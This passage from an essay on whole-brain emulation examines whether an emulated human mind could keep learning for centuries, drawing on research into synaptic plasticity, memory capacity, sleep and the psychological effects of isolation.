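After several centuries, an emulation running at ordinary speed might know ten fields as well as a working expert knows one, which no living person does. But Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly outperforming humans in virtually all domains. In each of its ten fields, the emulation would be competing with specialists who gave that field all their time, and the studies of practice and of scientific careers give little reason to expect it to beat the best of them by a wide margin. The best-supported outcome is therefore a human mind with roughly the original person's talent and broader knowledge than anyone has ever had.

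History gives the best reason to hope for more. An engineering student who knows calculus can solve problems that defeated Archimedes, with a brain that is probably no better than his. Knowledge can extend what a human mind can do, and a mind that lived long enough might make several advances as large as the invention of calculus. But advances of that size came from many people trying different things, most of whom failed, and we have no example of one person making several in a row. An emulated mind would also have to remember what it had learned centuries earlier.

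## Could it keep learning, or would its memory fill up?

An emulated mind could learn only if its model included plasticity, the lasting changes by which a brain learns. Without plasticity, it would be worse off than Henry Molaison, an American whose surgeon removed most of his hippocampus in 1953 to treat severe epilepsy. The brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories of facts and events. Molaison kept most of his older memories and could hold a conversation, but he soon forgot it. He could still learn some skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror, and he improved from one day to the next though he never remembered practising.

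An emulation with fixed synapses could not do even that, though it could still read its own notes and think about whatever its current neural activity held in working memory.

### The rules a scan doesn't show

Plasticity covers several processes. After a burst of spikes, some synapses become stronger or weaker for a few seconds at most. Longer-lasting changes often depend on timing. A synapse typically strengthens if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if the spike arrives just after. Dopamine and other neuromodulators affect whether such a change lasts. Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones.

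Most of the largest brain simulations so far have kept their synapses fixed. Many simulation programs can adjust the strength of synapses based on when neurons fire, but *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) reports that the pattern of connections typically stays the same while a simulation runs. GeNN, a simulator for graphics processors, only recently gained a flexible tool for growing and removing connections. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models also leave out neuromodulation. They list full plasticity, including growth and pruning, among the requirements for a minimal brain emulation.

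A scan can't supply the missing rules because it shows preserved tissue at a single moment. A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength, but not to how that strength would change after the next spike. That depends partly on receptors and other molecules that electron microscopes barely reveal. Researchers even disagree about whether a wiring map can show that learning has occurred. After one team looked for signs of learning in the smell circuit of a fly larva, *Reply to Castro et al* (Chapochnikov, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2023) rejected both the team's hypotheses and its analysis.

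Two synapses of equal strength can also respond differently to the same event. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) weakened a model synapse after either a short or a long series of strengthening events. Its strength just before the weakening was about the same in both cases, but the weakening lasted after the short series and soon wore off after the long one. A scan that measured only the synapse's size would miss this difference.

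Small errors in an emulation's rules for changing synapses might not show up for years. Benna and Fusi found that their model's memory got drastically worse when synaptic strengthening and weakening were out of balance. An emulation with a slight imbalance could pass every test in its first month and still lose its memories over a century.

### How much a brain can hold

Estimates of how much an emulation with correctly modeled plasticity could store differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, mainly because they measure different things.

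In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people retain, using a method that Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. To allow for guessing, he often compared people who had seen the material with people who hadn't. He then divided the information people retained by the time they had spent studying, and got about two bits a second for every kind of material, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits. Merkle thought the figure was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

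Other researchers start from the synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied a block of rat hippocampus six thousandths of a millimetre across. They found places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in each pair had received the same signals, so any difference in size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In 17 pairs from three rats, the sizes typically varied by only about 8%. Across the whole block, the largest synapse was 60 times the size of the smallest. Given that variation, the range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

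Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. The earlier method assumed that synapses come in every size between the smallest and the largest, so adding one unusually large synapse raised its count from 26 sizes to 39. The new method sorts synapses into size groups and counts only the groups that contain some. It found 24 sizes, or 25 with the same extra synapse. Samavat and colleagues put the capacity between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. They warn that it varies between brain regions and with the synapses' history, so applying a figure from young rats to a whole human brain is a rough guess.

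| What the estimate counts | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| What a person retains over a lifetime (Landauer) | Somewhat over 10^9 | A few hundred megabytes |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.1 to 4.59 bits each (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1 to 4.6 × 10^14 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |

The synapse figures give the space needed to record the strength of every synapse. Much of that information has nothing to do with remembered facts, and the brain may store the same memory many times over. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives only an upper bound on memory capacity. The usable capacity is the amount a network of synapses can store and reliably retrieve.

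### How long it would take to fill

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Memory champions do little better. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second.

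At 10 bits a second, an emulated mind would need about 1.5 million subjective years to take in 59 terabytes. Someone who learned at that rate day and night for a century would take in less than four gigabytes.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers contest the figure of 10 bits a second, and that speech carries about 39. Even at 40 bits a second, filling the memory would take about 370,000 years. More seriously, the figure may leave out much of what the brain learns. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so the difference isn't counted, though the typist's brain might still learn from it.

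*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) instead bases its calculation on sensory input. It takes an estimate of ten million bits a second for vision and divides it by 100 because much of the signal is repetitive. At the resulting 100,000 bits a second, it would take about 133 years to receive enough information to set every synapse in the brain.

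Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning from the senses probably adds very little. They discuss kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which rewired part of their visual cortex. The kittens' brains had learned that edges lie within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, which amounts to about two bits. But this is one simple fact about the visual world, and learning to recognise thousands of faces and objects presumably takes far more bits, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

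Every synapse has some strength before the brain learns anything, so storing a new memory means changing synapses that may already help to store old ones. Both calculations leave this out, because they treat the brain as a disk that starts empty. An emulated mind could therefore start losing memories long before it had taken in 59 terabytes.

### How new memories overwrite old ones

Theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s. In early models, a network could hold a number of memories proportional to its size, but its synapses could grow stronger without limit. In 1994, Daniel Amit and Stefano Fusi showed what happens when synapses have a maximum strength, as real ones must.

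Suppose each of N synapses can be only strong or weak. A new memory is a random pattern of strong and weak, and each synapse adopts its part of the pattern with probability q. Immediately afterwards, the match between the synapses and the pattern is q. Each later memory overwrites a fraction q of what remains, so after n more memories the match is q(1 − q)^n. Chance alone produces matches of about 1/√N. The memory is therefore readable only while

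q√N × (1 − q)^n > 1

For 100 trillion synapses, √N is ten million. If q is one half, a new memory starts out five million times stronger than the noise but disappears after 22 more memories, which takes 22 minutes at one memory a minute. If q is one in a million, a new memory starts out only ten times stronger than the noise but lasts through about 2.3 million later ones, or a little over four years at the same rate. Synapses that learn faster record new memories more strongly but lose them sooner.

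Barrett and van Rossum (2008) found in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that when each neuron has a fairly small number of synapses, comparable to the number in real brains, synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much as ones with unlimited strength.

Benna and Fusi proposed a way for a synapse to learn quickly and forget slowly. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers, each larger than the last, connected by increasingly narrow tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change seeps slowly into the larger beakers, which later help keep the first at its new level. In a real synapse, the beakers would correspond to chemical processes that run at different speeds.

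In this model, a memory's strength is proportional to one over the square root of its age, so a 500-year-old memory would be a tenth as strong as a five-year-old one. The number of memories the network can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of synapses, while in the best earlier models it grew only with the square root of that number. Benna and Fusi say this could raise a human brain's capacity by a factor of nearly ten million. A brain storing one memory a minute would take millions of years to reach the limit.

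That result depends on the favourable assumptions that memories are random and have nothing in common, and that whatever reads them out has access to the strength of every relevant synapse. It also requires at least one process slow enough to preserve a trace for the whole period. Once a memory is older than the slowest process can support, it fades much faster, and extra synapses don't help. There was little selection pressure for synapses that keep traces for much longer than a human life, so a faithful emulation might begin to lose its early memories after a century or two, even with plenty of capacity left.

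Forgetting has causes other than overwriting. Hardt, Nader and Nadel's *Decay happens* discusses the idea that the brain actively removes some memories, depending on how relevant or recent they are. If so, an accurate emulation would do the same.

### Fast and slow learning

Real memories overlap, which can make the damage worse. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained an artificial neural network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the sums it had learned first, an effect researchers call catastrophic interference.

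People forget too, but rarely so completely. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that this is because the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus records an event quickly, then replays it many times, partly during sleep. The cortex learns a little from each replay, mixed in with older material. In simulations, they trained a network on ordinary birds and fish, then taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim. Training on penguins alone damaged what it had learned about other animals, but mixing penguins with the earlier examples did little damage, though the network learned about penguins more slowly.

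An emulation would need working versions of both systems and of the signals that control replay. It is unclear how well this would work with several centuries of knowledge. If old knowledge needs regular replay to survive, the emulation would have more and more to replay in the same amount of time.

### Does knowing more make a mind slower?

An emulated mind might keep its memories but take longer to find them. Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014), in *The myth of cognitive decline*, argue that this already happens to older people. They trained computer models of learning on increasing amounts of material, and the models' performance changed much as people's does with age. The Conversation's *The myth of age related cognitive decline* describes a model that became slower at recognising words simply because it had learned more. Older people also find it harder to memorise unrelated pairs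 of words. According to Medical Xpress (2014), Ramscar's team attributes this to older people's greater knowledge of which words don't belong together.

Patrick Rabbitt, a psychologist who specialises in ageing, objected that the model leaves out forgetting, which would stop the store from growing indefinitely (quoted in The Neurocritic's *Hot Topic*, 2014). Ramscar published a response. Denise Park, another specialist, told National Geographic (2014) that brain scans show that areas involved in learning, reasoning and memory shrink even in healthy older people. She thought ageing and accumulated knowledge might both slow people down.

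Clutter may also come from poorer attention. Amer and colleagues argue, in a review quoted in MindBlog's *Older adults store too much information* (2022), that older people control their attention less well and so store irrelevant material, which later gets in the way. The extra material is sometimes useful. Baycrest's *Older adults store too much information* describes an experiment in which distracting words appeared on top of pictures. Some of the words were later answers to questions, and having seen them helped older people but not younger people.

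If shrinkage or weaker attention causes the slowing, an emulation that did not age would largely avoid it. If Ramscar is right, the slowing would continue for as long as the emulation kept learning. Nobody can separate the causes well in living people, who gain knowledge and lose brain tissue over the same decades.

Slower recall might not matter much anyway. In laboratory tests, people choose between alternatives at about 5 bits a second. If searching memory worked the same way, ten times as much knowledge would add 3.3 bits to each search, or about 0.7 seconds. That delay would be negligible for a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human. Retrieving the wrong memory, or none at all, would be a bigger problem because running faster wouldn't fix it.

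Prior knowledge can also make learning easier. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats that already knew which flavours of food lay in which places could learn new pairs in a single trial. *Age and cognitive skills* found that people's literacy and numeracy declined only at later ages, and not inevitably if they kept using them. But *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reports that older people have more trouble unlearning recent associations that no longer apply, and that slower thinking explains only part of this. An emulated scholar might therefore learn a new language easily but struggle to give up a theory it had used for 200 years.

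### Ways to extend memory

The easiest remedy is to keep records. A thousand years of input at 10 bits a second would fit in less than 40 gigabytes, but rereading it would be slow. At about 40 bits a second, within the range Zheng and Meister give for reading, reviewing a full record of one 16-hour day would take four hours. So an emulation would have to rely on summaries and searches, and remember enough to know what to search for. Notes would also do little to restore a lost skill.

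Builders could add simulated brain tissue to store more memories. In Benna and Fusi's model, doubling the number of synapses nearly doubles the number of memories, while in older models it increases the number by only about 40%. At eight bytes per synapse, a second set of 100 trillion synapses would need another 800 terabytes of working memory. It would also roughly double the computation, so the mind would run at about half its speed on the same machine. Connecting the new tissue to an adult brain would remain an unsolved problem.

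Changing the existing synapses might take fewer resources. In the beaker model, each extra process lengthens the longest timescale about fourfold, so two more would stretch a century to about 1,600 years. The slowest process can work with two levels, so the additions might need only a few bits per synapse. But this would work only if real synapses resemble the model, and an error would affect every memory at once.

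The owners could also save the whole brain state at intervals. At eight bytes per synapse, a copy every ten years for a thousand years would take up about 80,000 terabytes. If the emulation went back to an earlier state, it would recover what it had known then and lose everything it had learned since. Copying a single memory from the old state into the current brain would raise the same unsolved problem as merging two copies. The owners could instead run the old copy separately and let the older mind question it. That would double the hardware needed while both were running, and if the copy was conscious, someone would have to decide whether to switch it off afterwards.

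Nobody has tested any of these remedies on an emulated mind. Only ordinary notes have a long record of use, and nobody has relied on their own notes for longer than a human lifetime.

### A mind aged 500

We don't know whether a 500-year-old emulated mind would still remember its first century. The longest human studies of memory cover about 50 years. In 1975, the psychologist Harry Bahrick and his colleagues tested nearly 400 Americans on their high-school classmates. People who had left school 35 years earlier still recognised about 90% of the faces, but they could recall far fewer names without help. Recognition was worse in the oldest group, who had left almost 50 years earlier, though ageing may explain some of that.

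The mind would most likely keep the knowledge and skills it went on using but forget most individual events from its first century. Living people do the same over a few decades, and they keep learning. How much the mind would forget depends mainly on the slowest processes in human synapses, which nobody has measured over more than a small part of a lifetime.

It is even harder to say whether new learning would slow down. A brain that protected old memories well might have little capacity to change, while one that stayed as adaptable as a young adult's might forget more. Human brains seem to keep a workable balance for about 80 years, but we have no evidence that it would last for 500.

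## Would it need to sleep?

Sleep seems to help living brains learn new things without losing old ones. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, imagine a military version of an emulated mind "without the need for sleep, or rest of any sort", but they don't argue that this is possible. Whether it is depends on why brains sleep, which biologists haven't settled. A software copy has no living tissue to maintain, so it could do without sleep if that is all sleep does, but it would probably need sleep if sleep also maintains what the brain has learned.

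### Clearing waste and protecting cells

Brain cells produce waste, including amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Xie and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Drives Metabolite Clearance from the Adult Brain*, proposed that sleep clears this waste. They put dye into the fluid around the brains of mice and found that about 95% less dye entered the cortex when the mice were awake than when they were asleep. The gaps between cells took up 14% of the cortex in waking mice and 23% in sleeping ones, which would let fluid through more easily during sleep. In another test, on 77 mice, radioactive amyloid-beta injected into the cortex disappeared twice as fast during sleep.

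Miao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Brain clearance is reduced during sleep and anesthesia*, found the opposite. They injected a dye into the brain tissue and measured how much of it reached another region a few millimetres away. Less dye would arrive if the brain cleared more of it on the way. Mice given salt water instead of an anaesthetic had cleared 70 to 80% of the dye by the time its concentration peaked. Anaesthetised mice cleared much less, and sleeping mice cleared less than mice kept awake. Miao and colleagues suggest that dye built up in the sleeping brains in the 2013 study because it left slowly, rather than because it entered quickly.

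That explanation doesn't cover the radioactive amyloid-beta, which Xie's team had injected directly into the cortex. Miao and colleagues also used a very small dye molecule, and they accept that larger ones may behave differently. Maiken Nedergaard, who led the 2013 study, complained in The Transmitter's *New method reignites controversy over brain clearance during sleep* that the sleeping mice were catching up on sleep after five hours of deprivation. She also said the new study had too few controls for damage from the injections. Jason Rihel, a sleep researcher at University College London, thought some of the technical worries were valid but found the measurements of how dye spreads compelling.

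The dispute matters little for an emulation, which would produce no amyloid-beta. But Xie and colleagues note that the size of the gaps between cells probably affects how chemical signals spread, so an accurate model might have to make the gaps grow and shrink even with no waste to remove.

Another theory is that sleep protects cells from a side effect of using oxygen. A cell's mitochondria pass electrons along a chain to make ATP, the cell's fuel. When a cell has plenty of ATP, more electrons leak out of the chain and form reactive molecules that damage the cell's membranes. In *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. These neurons are fairly quiet while a fly is awake, so they use little ATP. After a 12-hour night without sleep, their ATP was about 20% above the rested level,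 and the activity of 122 genes had changed, mainly genes involved in mitochondria and synapses.

Such changes could be a result of tiredness rather than its cause, so Sarnataro and colleagues also altered the cells directly. When they made the mitochondria waste energy, which uses up spare electrons, the flies slept less. When they used light to power ATP production, so that the electrons weren't needed for it, the flies fell asleep. They conclude that sleep "may be an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism".

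A computer program has no such metabolism, so if this were the only reason for sleep, an emulated mind wouldn't need any. But Sarnataro and colleagues think sleep has probably taken on other functions since it first evolved, such as adjusting synapses and consolidating memories.

### Weakening synapses overnight

The psychiatrists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli think the main function of sleep is to weaken synapses overall while preserving most of the differences between them. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, described in *Time to Be SHY?* (2012), learning during the day strengthens more connections than it weakens. Without sleep, synapses would use more and more energy, useful signals would be harder to tell from noise, and the brain would eventually run out of room to learn. An emulation wouldn't need to save this energy, but it would have the other two problems if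 its synapses followed the same rules.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from electron microscopy. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* describes a study of 7,149 dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, in the cortex of 12 young mice. After about seven hours of sleep, the contact area of each synapse was on average 18% smaller than after seven hours awake. The result was the same whether the mice had stayed up by choice at night or because researchers gave them new objects to explore during the day, so neither stress nor the time of day explains it. Evidence from people is scarcer because most ways of measuring synapses are invasive, but *Sleep deprivation increases levels of the synaptic density marker SV2A* reports the expected increase.

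The neuroscientist Marcos Frank agrees that sleep affects plasticity but doubts this account of how. In *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* (2012), he called the hypothesis elegant and its mechanisms "mysterious". Other researchers have found that deep sleep strengthens some synapses. *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* explores the disagreement with computer models of cortical neurons. Under the usual spike-timing rule, sleep-like firing strengthened synapses and wake-like firing weakened them. The models matched Tononi and Cirelli's hypothesis only under the reversed rule. A scan doesn't reveal these rules, so we couldn't learn from it what a night's sleep would do to an emulation's synapses.

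Replay may be a separate reason to sleep. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats learned a maze less well. Rats also replay events while resting awake, so an emulated mind might get some of the benefit from resting awake too, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

### Simulated networks that needed sleep

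If sleep keeps a learning network stable, simulated networks with no cells to maintain might also need it. *Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep* (Watkins, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of spiking neurons that became unstable while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were training it to pick out recurring features in photographs. Each synapse changed according to the activity of the two neurons it joined, with no feedback on whether the network was right. The connections kept getting stronger until neurons fired all the time and the features became meaningless.

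Watkins and colleagues then kept the same learning rule but alternated the photographs with periods of random noise that rose and fell in slow waves, roughly like the input neurons receive in deep sleep. During these periods, the connections of any neuron that responded to the noise weakened, and the network stayed stable. However, they ran out of computing time before the network had finished learning, and they illustrated the effect with a few typical neurons rather than measuring it over many runs.

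*Sleep-Based Homeostatic Regularization* (Massey, Hubin and colleagues, 2026) measured how sleep affects a neural network's accuracy. The network had 475 neurons and had to tell apart noisy pictures of four shapes. It averaged 94.9% correct with regular sleep phases and 43.2% without them, while guessing would give 25%. The paper also tested four harder sets of images, each with ten categories. Its statistical model implies a typical accuracy on these of about 25% without sleep, 62% with the sleep setting at 20%, and 42% at the maximum setting, so too much sleep reduced the benefit.

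These experiments show that such networks need something to restrain their synapses, but not that it has to be sleep. Massey and colleagues' sleepless network had few other restraints. They trained a second network by calculating how each connection contributed to the network's errors, and it scored about 82% with or without sleep. Garrett Kenyon, who worked on the Los Alamos study, says in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Artificial brains may need sleep too* (2020) that most AI researchers never encounter the problem because their systems regulate activity with mathematical operations on the whole network.

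The owners of an emulation could try the same thing, since their software could read and adjust every synapse between one simulated moment and the next. The difficulty would be knowing how much to change each one. During sleep, Massey and colleagues' program repeatedly replaced each synapse's strength w with

w_target × (w / w_target)^λ

where λ was 0.9997. After 1,000 steps, a synapse at ten times the target strength falls to about 5.5 times, and one at twice the target falls to 1.7 times. The order stays the same, but the strongest synapses lose the most. In real brains, according to *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories*, sleep mainly weakens synapses that are already weak and largely spares strong ones. If the owners used the wrong formula on a person's synapses every night, they could slowly damage the memories they were trying to protect.

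It might be safer to copy what the sleeping brain does. In deep sleep, groups of cortical neurons alternate between firing and falling silent together. *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions* describes an experiment in which researchers kept mice awake, then used light to force this pattern on part of the cortex in one hemisphere. Thirty minutes of it reduced molecular markers of synaptic strength. If this pattern does the same job as sleep, an emulation could rest one region at a time while the others kept working. Dolphins do something similar, sleeping with half the brain at a time. The emulation would presumably be worse at anything that needed the resting region.

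### Tired without needing rest

A faithful copy could also feel sleepy when it didn't need sleep, because it would reproduce the signals for tiredness as well as the reasons for it. *A half-center oscillator regulates sleep pressure* explains that in flies, leaking electrons lead to the breakdown of fats in the membranes of sleep-control neurons. The fragments act on a channel that affects how readily those neurons fire, and when the neurons fire, the fly falls asleep. In people, a chemical called adenosine builds up in the brain during waking and promotes sleep, and caffeine keeps people alert by blocking adenosine's receptors. A daily clock in the hypothalamus also makes people sleepy at night.

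Whether an emulated person would get tired therefore depends partly on how much chemistry the builders include. If the model tracked these chemicals accurately, the person would want to go to bed after about 16 subjective hours. At 1,000 times normal speed, that would mean sleeping for 29 seconds in every minute and a half. A model that tracked only spikes would have no adenosine, but it would still contain the neurons that control sleep. The builders would have to give those neurons some input, and if they chose a constant value, the person might be permanently alert or permanently drowsy.

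Switching tiredness off might be easy. When Sarnataro and colleagues broke up the mitochondria in flies' sleep-control neurons, the flies slept less and didn't catch up after a sleepless night. In an emulation, the owners might only have to hold one chemical at its morning level. If sleep only protects cells, this would do no harm. If synapses need sleep too, the emulated person would still need it but would no longer feel tired.

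People can be impaired without feeling it. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, even the six-hour group did as badly on some tests as people who had gone without sleep for a night or two. But the volunteers reported feeling only slightly sleepy and seemed largely unaware of how much worse they had become. An emulated scholar with no sense of tiredness could go much longer without noticing its impairment, so its owners would need to test its memory and reactions rather than ask how it felt.

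An emulation would probably suffer some of the harm from sleep loss if the cause lies in the network of neurons. Xie and colleagues note that sleep loss impairs learning, slows reactions and commonly triggers seizures. A seizure is a burst of uncontrolled firing, which a simulated brain could also have.

Other harms probably depend on the body. Xie and colleagues also cite evidence that continuous sleep deprivation kills flies and rodents within days or weeks. In 2020, Dragana Rogulja's laboratory at Harvard traced the deaths of sleepless flies to reactive molecules in the gut. Flies that got antioxidants lived about as long as usual despite hardly sleeping. An emulation would have no gut to damage, though we can't infer from the flies' survival how well they could learn.

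### How much time would it save?

Someone who sleeps eight hours a day is awake for 16. Without sleep they would have 24, so the most they could gain is

24 / 16 = 1.5 times as many waking hours

An emulation that never slept would have 1.5 times as much waking time as one that slept a third of the time. That would be useful, but it is the same gain as raising a speed-up from 1,000 to 1,500. If cost rises in proportion to speed, the owners could get it by paying for 50% more computing. Cutting sleep from a third of the emulation's time to 20% would increase its waking time by a factor of only 1.2.

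Sleep would be even less of a drawback if the emulation spent its days working with ordinary people. It might have to run at human speed to talk to them, but it could run faster while asleep. If the hardware could reach a speed-up of 1,000, the emulation could get a full night's sleep in 29 seconds.

Abolishing sleep would matter more to someone who owned a million emulated workers, already running as fast as the hardware allowed, than to someone hoping to make a single mind superintelligent. The extra hours would add as much work as another 500,000 workers. But 1.5 times as much waking time is hardly worth risking a single mind's ability to learn, so its owners would do better to let it sleep until they knew why it needed to.

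### Restarting from a rested copy

The short-lived copies Hanson imagines would avoid both sleep and tiredness, because each would start from the saved state of a rested worker. This would work whatever sleep is for, since returning to the saved state would reset both the synapses and the chemistry of tiredness.

It would also erase everything the copy had learned that day. That might not matter for a job that takes a few hours, such as checking a contract, if only the result is needed afterwards. It would be a serious problem for research, because a copy that started each morning from the same saved state would have to catch up by reading notes. If a full record of one 16-hour day takes four hours to read, by the fifth morning the copy would need all its waking hours to read about the first four days. A good summary would be much quicker to read, but it would leave out most of the half-formed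 ideas and practical skill that a researcher picks up.

The owners could instead reset only the chemistry and leave the synapses as they were. The emulation would then wake up alert and remember the previous day. But this amounts to switching off the tiredness signal once a day, so it is safe only if the synapses don't need sleep. The owners would still have to find out whether that is true before relying on resets for a mind meant to study for centuries.

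### An experiment on small animals

Sleep deprivation experiments can't easily show why animals sleep, because keeping an animal awake disturbs its metabolism, learning and stress levels all at once. An emulation would let researchers change one of these at a time and start every test from the same brain state.

An emulated zebrafish larva would be a good first subject because researchers could compare it with existing measurements from living fish. For *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* (2024), Suppermpool, Lyons and colleagues repeatedly imaged all the excitatory synapses on single neurons. The larvae gained synapses while awake and lost them during sleep, though this varied with the type of neuron. They lost the most when they slept after a long time awake. Researchers running the emulation would first check that the emulated larva did the same. They would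 then leave out cell damage, switch off the tiredness signal, and keep three versions awake for several simulated weeks. The table shows what each theory predicts.

| Version kept awake | Sleep only protects cells | Sleep keeps synapses in range | Sleep is needed for replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses can change | Learns normally | Firing becomes unstable and learning fails | Firing stays stable but older memories fade |
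| Synapses are fixed | Stable, learns nothing lasting | Stable, learns nothing lasting | Stable, learns nothing lasting |
| Synapses can change, and a program rescales them every day | Learns normally if the rescaling does no harm | Learns normally if the rescaling is right | Older memories still fade |

The version with fixed synapses is a control. If it also broke down, something other than learning would be at fault, perhaps the model itself. More than one theory could be right. In that case, the first version might become unstable and the third might still lose its older memories.

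The result would depend on how accurate the emulation's rules for plasticity were. The builders would need to measure those rules in living fish first, because if they had instead adjusted them until the larva stayed stable without sleep, the experiment couldn't show whether it needed sleep. A larva also has no cortex like ours and far less to remember. Even if it did well without sleep, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with an emulated mouse before trying it on an emulated person.

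## Would it stay sane, motivated and the same person?

However good its memory, an emulated mind could study for centuries only if it stayed well and kept wanting to work. In 1993, Vinge thought that a prisoner locked in a house, thinking a million times faster than the captors, could escape but "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". In the same essay, he wrote that after a few thousand years an immortal mind that stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person".

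Vinge gave no evidence for either remark, and his figures are inconsistent. At a speed-up of a million, a week outside is about 19,000 subjective years, so the mind would become a tape loop on about the second day, long before it burned out. He probably guessed both figures. Still, a mind could break down or run out of things to care about, and there is some evidence on how people cope with isolation and monotony.

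### Isolation and monotony

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small cubicle. Goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs kept the students from feeling things with their hands, and a steady hum covered other sounds. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions and hallucinations. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes a student who saw a small rocket ship fire at him and felt the pellets hit his arm. Some students quit after a day and others stayed for six. The hallucinations stopped when they left, but headaches and trouble studying sometimes lasted another 24 hours. Lawes's *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia* notes that not every later experiment found such strong effects.

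Prisoners in solitary confinement can see and hear normally, but they spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with almost no company. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared them with other prisoners. In the five studies with usable symptom scores, which covered 4,517 people, isolated prisoners scored on average 0.45 of a standard deviation worse. That would put the typical isolated prisoner in worse mental health than about two thirds of the others. In a separate study of 229,274 people, those who had been in solitary were 1.78 times as likely to kill themselves within a year of release.

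Some of that difference may have existed beforehand. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 1.23 times the odds of being isolated as punishment. The studies that followed prisoners through isolation lasted only two or three months, and their results differed. In Denmark, isolated prisoners stayed anxious and depressed while other prisoners improved, whereas in Canada both groups improved. Much longer isolation doesn't destroy everyone. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary in Louisiana and wrote a well-regarded memoir after his release in 2016. But he could read and sometimes talk to other prisoners, and his case alone doesn't show how most people would fare.

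Antarctic winter crews have company and work to do, so they are a closer match for an emulated scholar. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a study of Japanese crews, cites earlier work in which 5.2% of crew members developed a psychiatric disorder during their stay. Milder problems are much more common. *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine* reports that about 95% of the crew at a Ukrainian station had poor sleep, headaches or low mood in winter, compared with about half in other seasons. These people had volunteered, and they knew they would go home after about a year.

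Knowing the end date may affect how people cope. *During the Long Way to Mars*, a study of volunteers who spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft, reports that in several polar studies symptoms worsened after the midpoint of an expedition and eased towards the end. An emulated scholar with a thousand years of work ahead would have no end that near to look forward to.

Researchers don't know which part of an Antarctic winter does the harm. *Exercise in Isolation* lists lack of sunlight, changes in food and exercise, loneliness, sensory deprivation and restricted company among the possible causes. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* adds monotony and lack of privacy. An emulation with sped-up surroundings could avoid many of these conditions.

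| Condition | Who experienced it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing to see, hear or touch | McGill students | A detailed virtual world |
| No daylight | Antarctic crews | A virtual sun, if the model includes the brain's response to light |
| Cramped, unchanging rooms | Prisoners, Antarctic crews | Large and varied virtual places |
| Almost no company | Prisoners | Other emulated minds running at the same speed |
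| The same few companions | Antarctic crews | A whole community of emulated minds, at much greater cost |
| No freedom to leave | Prisoners, Antarctic crews | A decision by the owners |

The isolation studies therefore count heavily against running one fast mind alone, as in Vinge's locked house, and much less against running a community. But a technical fault could be disastrous. If the virtual world of an emulation running at 1,000 times life speed failed on a Friday evening and nobody noticed for 60 hours, the person would spend almost seven subjective years with nothing to see or hear. At that speed, the longest McGill stay would take less than nine minutes of outside time. The owners would need software that paused the mind as soon as its virtual world failed.

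### Would it become rigid with age?

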